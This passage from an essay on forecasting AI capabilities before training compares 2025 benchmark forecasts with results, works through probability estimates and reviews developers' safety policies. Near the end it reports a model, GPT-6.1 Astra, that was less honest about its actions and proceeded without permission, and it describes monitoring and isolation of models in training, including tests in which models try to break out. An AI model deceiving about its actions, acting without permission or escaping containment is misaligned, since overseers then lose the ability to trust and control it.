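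The backtest was also much easier than the real forecast. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the real forecast was for January 2026, almost a year away. Its benchmarks tested question answering, but the real forecasts were for agents that use tools. Zhang and colleagues' backtests of the capability boundary had a similar weakness, because they stayed within the range of compute already in the data.

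### The results at the end of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey about the same benchmarks, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience working in or studying AI, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical group.

Epoch AI later compared the answers with the best scores reported by the end of 2025. The table also includes the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a program run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a solution better than the expert's can score more than 1.

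| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Survey median | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Best reported scores usually reflect strong elicitation, so they can overstate the error in the low forecasts, which assume simple elicitation. SWE-bench Verified allows a fairer comparison because Claude Opus 4.5, which scored the 80.9% according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, also scored 76.8% in a minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues' low forecast was about 23 points below even the minimal-scaffold score. Their two forecasts were 33 points apart, but the two actual scores differed by only about 4.

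One likely cause is that the researchers fitted their curves almost entirely to models that did not reason at length before answering, so the forecasts made no allowance for models that learn to use more inference compute. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that some of the researchers thought their estimates too conservative for this reason. Newer models also need less help from a scaffold on programming tasks, so they do better with a simple one.

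Elo ratings also predicted agent skill only loosely. In the researchers' own data, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ratings within 11 points of each other, yet they solved 8%, 21% and 33% of SWE-bench Verified. A curve through the middle of such results will tend to underestimate whichever model makes the best agent.

The actual score on SWE-bench Verified was 81%, which was 6 points below the high forecast and 7 points below the survey median. Some respondents had reasoned that scores were on the steep part of an S-curve and that developers were training hard for this test. Epoch AI thought both arguments were sound, found the result slightly puzzling, and suggested that it might be chance. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since Opus 5 later scored 97%. The high forecast may also have been too high because it extrapolated gains from scaffolds that newer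 models no longer needed.

Cybench was the clearest miss for both methods. Planned Obsolescence reports that the 82% came from Opus 4.5 solving 32 of 39 tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had tried hard to get good performance from models on Cybench, so even their "high" forecast started from fairly weak results. The survey's organisers gave respondents a starting score of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implies that the odds of success would triple during the year. Tripling the odds from a starting score of 45% would have given about 71%, so the outdated figure may explain roughly half of the 20-point miss. Some respondents also expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

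Human results make the error on RE-Bench easier to judge. When METR gave skilled engineers eight hours per task, the median score was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast an agent slightly better than the median engineer, and by the end of the year an agent was close to the top tenth of engineers. Part of the difference came from elicitation. In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51, while the survey listed 0.61 for the best of 128 half-hour attempts. The final 1.13 is uncertain because Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which achieved it, was scored on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI also thinks that stronger models nobody had tested might have beaten it.

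Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach certain scores. They expected an agent to score 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than one did. The actual date fell inside their 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, too wide to guide a decision about a training run. They expected an agent with high elicitation to score 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with an interval that began in April 2026. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved every task in a 35-task subset, according to *Cybench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results. That is at least 87.5% of the full 40 tasks, and at least 90% if the model could solve any of the other five. Progress was therefore at or beyond the fast end of what Pimpale and colleagues had considered plausible.

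One new result can also change forecasts a lot. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The eventual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards was around 10 points too high. The median of all respondents, 40%, was almost exactly right, largely because these errors cancelled out.

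### Forecasts of danger levels

The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. OpenAI rated each area low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for hacking would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same change for acting autonomously. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three changes had happened by the end of 2025.

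The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. The three median forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. These results give no evidence that the respondents had skill, though three questions are too few to establish that they lacked it.

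OpenAI's definition helps explain the 30%. A model could reach the high level by enabling either an expert to develop a new kind of threat or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat. Many respondents argued that truly new threats were beyond the models, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated how much models would help non-experts, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that part of the definition. A report on OpenAI's Deep Research system, which Binksmith and colleagues quoted in May 2025, had already described OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

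Predicting a danger level also means predicting how a company will define and apply it. After OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about these weapons to end without a clear answer. Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score may not show when a company will decide that a model has reached a danger level. Gemini 3 Pro outscored the expert solutions on the five RE-Bench tasks that count towards the 1.13, yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) places its total RE-Bench score "substantially below the alert threshold" for dangerous acceleration or automation of AI research.

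### The trend in hacking

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI did not offer either trend as a prediction, and it is unsure whether the two models began a faster trend or were exceptions.

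The trends would have been far off as forecasts. Task length doubles every 8 months at the November rate and every 4.7 months at the February rate, so over two years it would grow 8-fold or about 34-fold. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight-hour tasks from there would take more than three years at the November rate and almost two at the February rate. Within months of the February estimate, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

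Six tasks are too few to measure either model's limit, and AISI had few measurements of how long those tasks take humans. The February estimate does not seem to depend on any one model, since it still falls between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But that check measures how well a curve fits past results, so it could not show that the next two models would depart from the trend. A forecaster also needs to allow for the trend changing.

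AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The trend therefore understates what an attacker using more tokens could do.

A model can change after it is first tested, which forecasts usually don't take into account. AISI tested one checkpoint of Mythos Preview and then received a newer one, which did better. The newer checkpoint completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that attack before. A forecast for a planned model should therefore include the further training its developer is likely to do after the first tests.

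### The size and direction of the errors

Some other forecasts for 2025 were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities in the scenario changed at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. One error came from a faulty graph. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the plotted pace, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' own model.

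Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes on Planned Obsolescence that she also overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. Staff at the AI Futures Project did better than most respondents on Cybench but did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench because they expected too much progress, according to the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

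Some forecasts were too high and others too low, so a developer cannot correct a forecast simply by raising it. The direction of the error varied by subject. People who expected rapid progress tended to forecast too high on programming, where developers were already working hard to raise scores. On hacking, the statistical forecast, the survey median and both of AISI's trends were too low. Hacking ability matters for the upper limit of the useful-but-manageable band, so forecasting it too low could lead a developer to train a model that it can't contain.

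The size of the errors is a reason not to rely on backtests. Pimpale and colleagues' four percentage forecasts had a typical error of about 21 points, more than twice the 9.5 points that the backtest suggested when measured in the same way. The two high-elicitation forecasts alone had a typical error of about 12 points. Survey respondents allowed for more uncertainty. Among those who gave a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the result, the range included the SWE-bench Verified score for 87% and the Cybench score for 70%.

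All of these figures rest on very little evidence. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts cover three benchmarks on a single date. Their errors are not independent, because the forecasts use the same line from release date to Elo rating and one model, Opus 4.5, set two of the three final scores. Developers were also rapidly adopting training for longer reasoning in 2025, and forecasts for another year might have had smaller errors or errors in the opposite direction. All of these forecasts were for the best model that anyone would have by a given date, so they could succeed even if every forecast about an individual training run would have failed. A developer needs a forecast for a particular planned model with a known amount of compute.

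Cotra's forecast for 2026 may prove too low, although her forecasts for 2025 were too high. She predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance that the true value would be above 40 hours. METR's newer figure is about a working week, near the top of her range, but METR has changed the tasks since she made the forecast.

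## Will a planned model be too weak, useful or too dangerous?

A developer can combine its forecasts of the gains from training and from elicitation to estimate the probability that a planned model will be too weak to be useful, useful but manageable, or too dangerous. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the model has an 80% chance of being useful but manageable, and almost all the risk of it being too dangerous comes from elicitation. The calculation is simple once somebody has chosen the test scores that separate the three outcomes. Choosing them is much harder, because experts disagree widely about which scores would show that a model is useful or dangerous.

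### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer's last model has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours, and the developer measures capability in doublings above that. It sets the lower edge of the useful range at 1 doubling (40 hours, a working week) and the upper edge at 4 (320 hours, about two months of work). It expects training to add 2 doublings and a year of elicitation to add 1 more.

Both expectations could be wrong, so the developer gives the training gain a standard deviation of 0.7 and the elicitation gain one of 0.8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, each gain has about a 95% chance of being within two standard deviations of its forecast. For the training gain, that range is 0.6 to 3.4 doublings.

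The expected total is 2 + 1 = 3 doublings, or a horizon of 160 hours. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.8^2} = \sqrt{1.13} \approx 1.06$$

The lower edge of the band is 2 doublings below the expected total, or 2/1.06 = 1.88 standard deviations. A normal distribution has 3% of its probability below that point. The upper edge is 1 doubling above the expected total, or 0.94 standard deviations, and 17% of the probability lies above it. The remaining 80% lies inside the band.

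A developer that left out elicitation would expect a total of 2 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.7. The upper edge of the band would then be 2.86 standard deviations above its forecast, so it would estimate only a 0.2% chance of landing above the band. A developer that knew the training gain would be exactly 2 doublings would still face an 11% chance of landing above the band because of elicitation alone.

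### Correlated errors

The two errors may not be independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, the calculation becomes

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.8^2 + 2\rho\,(0.7)(0.8)}$$

With ρ = 0.5, σ rises to 1.3 and the chance of landing above the band rises to 22%. A positive correlation is plausible because newer models have tended to gain more from large token budgets, so a training run that goes better than expected may also produce a model that gains more from elicitation. But training can also teach a model to do what a scaffold used to help it do, which would make the correlation negative.

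| Assumptions | Below | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| No elicitation | 8% | 92% | 0.2% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 6% | 72% | 22% |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 0.4% | 90% | 9% |
| Independent errors, lower edge at 2 | 17% | 65% | 17% |

A developer could estimate the correlation by checking whether its earlier models that beat their training forecasts also gained more than expected from elicitation. It will have only a handful of models to compare, so it should try several values for the correlation.

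The last model's horizon is also uncertain. If its 95% interval is three doublings wide, as it was in METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the planned model's chance of landing above the band rises from 17% to about 22%. A normal distribution gives little probability to a sudden break in the trend. Adding a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth two extra doublings would raise the original 17% to 24%.

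### How narrow a band can a forecast hit?

Raising the lower edge from 1 to 2 doublings cuts the chance of landing inside the band from 80% to 65%. The expected total is now exactly in the middle of the band, yet the model still has about a one-in-three chance of missing it. For a forecast in the middle of a band W doublings wide, the chance of landing inside is

$$P(\text{inside}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

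where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The chance is 38% if the band is one standard deviation wide, 68% if it is two wide and 95% if it is four wide. To be 95% sure of hitting a band two doublings wide, a developer would need a standard deviation of about half a doubling. METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, a finished model, was less precise than that.

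A developer can also widen the band. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a similar band, the "sweet spot", and notes that better countermeasures expand it. In the original example, safeguards that raised the upper edge from 4 to 5 would cut the chance of the model landing above the band from 17% to 3%. Halving the forecast error would have the same effect, but given the record of past forecasts, improving safeguards may be easier.

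### Useful by when, dangerous until when?

The example used one year of elicitation for both edges. However, the developer needs the model to be useful soon and to remain manageable for as long as a copy of the weights exists.

Suppose three months of work by the developer's staff adds 0.3 doublings (standard deviation 0.3), and three years of work by everyone with access adds 2 doublings (standard deviation 1.2). With the original edges, the model has a 4% chance of being too weak after three months and a 50% chance of being too dangerous within three years, compared with 17% within one year.

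If the two tests use different dates, the same model can fail both. With the lower edge of the useful range at 2 doublings, the model has a 35% chance of being too weak in its first three months, and it could still become too dangerous later.

The upper edge may also move during those three years. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help secure software, detect rogue AI systems and develop defences against biological weapons. If such work raised the upper edge by one doubling, the 50% would fall to 24%. A developer may not be able to count on this for every danger, since defenders may be slow to adopt new protections and nobody can recall a stolen copy in the meantime.

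### From a time horizon to a danger level

In November 2025, METR compared a forecast with a danger level in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The dangers it considered were AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast and AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run independently of humans.

METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It extrapolated each pair to April 2026, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI was already using an equally capable model privately. The 97.5th percentile of the results was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours unless a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute broke the trend.

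It then argued that 20 hours was still too low for either danger. If people must still spend a fraction f of the original time on a job, the most that AI can speed it up is

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{f}$$

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires f to be at most 10%. METR expected reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail to take more than that, at least in some areas, so the work would have to be almost fully automated. It also noted that agents capable of hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

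This is a good argument that the edge lies above 20 hours, but it doesn't show how far above. The 20-hour figure also depends on which tasks are used in the test. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in this evaluation and at 3.6 hours on its next set of tasks. Scaling 20 hours by the same ratio gives about 31 hours. METR's later estimate for the newest models, about a working week, is longer still, so the argument doesn't cover them.

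Other forecasters have suggested much longer horizons for related milestones. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a guess that AI research might start to speed up substantially at a horizon of about a month. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that an "Automated Coder" requires a one-year horizon at an 80% success rate. By definition, an AI company with one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

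A month is about three doublings from 20 hours, and a year is more than three doublings from a month, even before allowing for the stricter success rate. The forecasters aren't directly contradicting one another, because they chose different milestones. But a developer that wants one upper edge for AI research has to pick one of these milestones, and that choice matters more than any of the errors in the worked forecast.

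Such judgments can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's requirement was three years until Opus 4.6 impressed him and he cut it to one year, which lowered it by 1.6 doublings. Lowering the upper edge in the example by the same amount would raise the chance that the same model lands above it from 17% to 71%.

A model's horizon can also differ greatly between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on one class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about 4. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which is more than the width of the band in the example. If hacking resembles those tasks and alignment research doesn't, the two edges of the band need separate horizons.

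### Asking experts what a hacking score means

Another approach is to ask experts how much harm a given score implies. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did this for a cybercrime group attacking a large American company. For each of five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimated the group's chance of creating malware if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They then discussed their estimates and revised them.

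The assumed chance without AI was 25%. The experts thought the models of the time raised it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve practically all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. Claude Opus 4.6 has since solved most or all of Cybench, so by this estimate the 40–65% range may already apply.

Setting an upper edge requires someone to decide how much harm is acceptable. In the study's risk model, expected damage is the product of the number of attackers, their attempts per year, three probabilities of success and the damage per successful attack. If only the malware probability changes, raising it from 25% to 50% doubles the expected damage. If a developer set its upper edge at that doubling, even a perfect Cybench score wouldn't show whether a model had passed it, because the range of 40–65% includes 50%.

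The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates would have put this edge in different places. In the first group, the average estimate rose from 39% on the third task, which took the fastest human team two hours, to 58% on the fourth, which took four hours, so the edge would lie between those two tasks. In the second group, the average estimate for the fourth task was only 33%.

The first group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is much messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. These averages come from only three people in one group and two in the other, after Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. More participants would make the averages more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Murray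 and colleagues recommend resolving it with tests closer to the real activity, such as experiments that measure how much a model helps people carry it out.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller method that the same organization, SaferAI, has since developed. Experts estimate each part of a risk model at five levels of benchmark difficulty and give a range for each estimate. The method still relies on their judgment because no direct formula connects capability to risk.

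### Measuring usefulness directly

For the lower edge, a developer could measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same forecasting group as the earlier update, now prefers uplift to time horizons for predicting an Automated Coder. The forecasters doubt that any finite time horizon marks that milestone, but they do give figures for the corresponding coding uplift. Kokotajlo estimates about 20 times, and the group's full model gives 32.

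Although this makes the target clearer, it makes the starting point less certain. Kokotajlo assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. He estimates that current uplift is 2, which puts the milestone 21 months away. The milestone would be 13 months away if current uplift were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and nearly 45 months away if it were 1.04, the low end of METR's measurements.

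Measuring how much AI helps programmers is getting harder. METR's experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks programmers now gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but considers its new data very weak evidence of how much more.

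In a survey of 16 people at Anthropic, quoted in a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that a survey Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report gives little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Counting output is also unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

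None of these figures measures progress in alignment research. A developer could measure this by giving alignment researchers comparable projects, some with its latest model and some without, then asking reviewers to judge the results without knowing which projects used the model. That would help it set the lower edge of the useful range for its next model. It would also have to check how much the same model speeds up the development of more powerful AI, since much of the programming is similar in both kinds of work.

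### Should a developer act on such a forecast?

Even a rough forecast can help a developer choose the size of a training run. If a smaller run added 1.5 doublings instead of 2, with the same uncertainty, it would be safer, because the chance of landing above the band would fall from 17% to 8%. It would also be more likely to produce a useful model, because the expected total would now be in the middle of the band, raising the chance of landing inside from 80% to 84%.

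To use the forecast, the developer also has to state how much risk it will accept. To keep the chance of landing above the band at 1%, it would have to aim for a total of only about 1.5 doublings. The model would then have a 31% chance of being too weak. If a model above the band could cause a catastrophe, that may be acceptable, and some people would consider even the 1% risk far too high.

The main objection is that the boundaries between too weak, useful and too dangerous are too vague for such calculations. Anthropic (2026) found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials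 finish.

Anthropic had similar trouble with AI research. In April 2026, it clarified its threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, after readers found the wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026). Such a threshold is difficult to apply even to a finished model. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview, the growth rate of a combined capability score had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where the analysts divided the data. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Anthropic's admission that its most direct evidence is also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

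A forecaster can include some of this vagueness in the calculation. If each edge in the example is given a standard deviation of one doubling, the chance of landing above the band rises from 17% to 25%, and the chance of landing below it rises from 3% to 9%. This helps when experts disagree by about a doubling, but much less when they disagree about what the edge means, because a single probability would then average answers to different questions. In that case, the developer should make a separate forecast for each definition.

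Another objection is that treating capability as a single quantity is misleading. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calls this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and Carlsmith acknowledges that both capability and safety have many dimensions. A developer can partly address this by setting a separate upper edge for each danger. The model is too dangerous if it passes any of them, so the overall risk is at least as high as the largest separate risk.

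A forecast could also give a developer false confidence. Carlsmith warns that people have good reason to distrust a plan to race towards dangerous capabilities and stop at the last moment. A developer under commercial pressure could set the upper edge too high, report an 80% chance of success and go ahead. Publishing the edges before the forecast, and letting outsiders set or review them, would make this harder.

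Vague thresholds matter less when a planned model is far from all of them. METR could reach a conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without knowing exactly where the danger began, because its high-end forecast was below any level it considered dangerous. A developer can't use that argument for a model whose forecast range includes several plausible thresholds. Anthropic has responded to such uncertainty about finished models by applying the stricter safeguards. For a planned model, the equivalent would be to have those safeguards ready before training starts, or to choose a smaller training run.

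## Do developers and regulators ask for such forecasts?

Developers' safety policies mostly call for tests at set points in a model's development. Anthropic also required informal forecasts of further gains from elicitation, but only for models it had already trained, and it dropped that requirement in February 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, which is closer to the forecast a developer needs before training. Signing the Code is voluntary.

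### The forecast inside a testing schedule

A developer that tests its models at intervals has to make an assumption about how much they could improve between tests. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as FLOP, so a model with four times the effective compute of an older one performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute.

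The policy also set a sixfold buffer, so the tests should have raised the alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a danger level. The calculation below, which is not Anthropic's, checks whether six was enough. If effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test, and better elicitation is worth a factor of g per year, the buffer must be at least

$$\text{buffer} = 4 \cdot g^{\,m/12}$$

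where m is the number of months between tests. The formula assumes that the gains from training and elicitation multiply in full. The table applies it to the yearly rates discussed earlier, which are Anthropic's informal estimate and the range calculated by Lifland and colleagues.

| Yearly gain from elicitation | Buffer needed, tests every 3 months | Buffer needed, tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
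| 3-fold (Anthropic) | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 4-fold (lowest in the range) | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 10-fold (central) | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 40-fold (highest in the range) | 10.1 | 25.3 |

A sixfold buffer was therefore enough at Anthropic's own rate but not at the central rate. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval between tests to six months. It had found that three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. With the longer interval, a sixfold buffer would have been too small at every rate in the table.

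OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, summarised in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, using versions of the model fine-tuned for dangerous abilities. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that this might be wiser than Anthropic's fourfold step. In earlier research, models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a model's risks could conceivably change within a threefold increase. Testing at every doubling instead of every fourfold increase also halves every buffer in the table.

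Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold, which the company sets low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In the 2024 version, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Like Anthropic's buffer, an alert threshold depends on a forecast of how much models will improve between tests, and the alert comes too late if they improve faster than the company assumed.

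### The forecasts Anthropic required

By May 2025, Anthropic was asking for explicit forecasts. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or if six months of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured progress in these methods by calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

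In a full assessment, Anthropic's researchers had to show that, with a realistic attacker's resources, they could not get dangerous results from the model. Because safety training might hide an ability, they tested versions without it. They also considered what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts could add, and left a safety margin in case somebody stole the model and improved it in the following months. Anthropic wrote that estimating such future effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

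The researchers then had to forecast informally how much widely available elicitation methods might improve before the next full assessment, and how well the model would do on the same tests at that point. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for decisions about risk.

These forecasts were about a model Anthropic had already trained, but they could affect the next training run. If a model fell just short of a danger level, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

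Anthropic also planned for the case where a model needed stronger security than the company could provide. In that case, it would not train any other model of equal or greater capability. It would compare any new model with the existing one during pre-training, and pause if the new one matched it. This check was useful, but it compared pre-trained models by effective compute. Two models can be equal by that measure and still gain different amounts from post-training and elicitation, particularly on long tasks such as hacking.

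### What replaced them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer requires a forecast of how much more capability people will be able to get out of a model. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which the July revision requires every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's publicly released models and any models used internally that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It describes their capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

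Parts of the new policy still depend on expectations about future models. If Anthropic justifies a high level of risk by pointing to its competitors, it has to compare its current and future models with theirs. It also promises to delay development if it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research, has a clear lead over competitors, and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk. To keep that promise, it has to predict what its next model will be able to do.

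The threshold for automated AI research includes a forecast too. Anthropic will treat it as met if AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It will also treat it as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so in Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows 9-fold a year would have to grow 81-fold. But this forecast is about the whole field, so a developer could get it right and still misjudge a particular training run.

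In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to review certain past decisions, such as missed goals and changes to its safeguards, but it doesn't have to check whether its earlier expectations about capability were correct. Without that check, outsiders have little basis for judging how far to trust its next forecast.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has moved towards requiring evidence during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

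Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. A capability forecast could strengthen such a case, because the safeguards have to work against the model that exists at the end of the run. Forecasting is also easier at that stage because the developer has a base model to test. By then, however, the developer has already used the pre-training compute and created weights that somebody could steal.

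A safety case must also address more than capability. The blogger Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Even a perfect forecast of the model's skill would not have predicted these problems. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning. Zvi doubted that the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

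By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, and no longer gives it live internet access. Strict isolation makes the developer less dependent on an accurate forecast, since it can limit the harm from a model that turns out more capable than expected. But the developer still has to predict how strong the isolation must be. OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest existing models try to break out, and the model in training may become better at breaking out than they are.

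OpenAI sets some rules by comparison with an earlier model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's fastest monitoring rules apply to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff must pause a suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. Before a run starts, someone has to estimate whether the new model will reach Sol's level, though the rule doesn't require anyone to decide exactly where danger begins.

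### A threshold that is easy to forecast

OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal leaves the exact thresholds open. One suggested measure of progress is perplexity, which is a simple function of the loss L:

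$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2.

Developers predict loss better than any other quantity before training, so they could probably forecast quite accurately whether a planned run would cross a perplexity threshold. But a better scaffold or a larger token budget doesn't change a model's perplexity, so a model could stay below the threshold for years while people found ways to do much more with it. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and those tests would be essential for judging the upper edge of the range in which models are useful but manageable.

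### What the law requires

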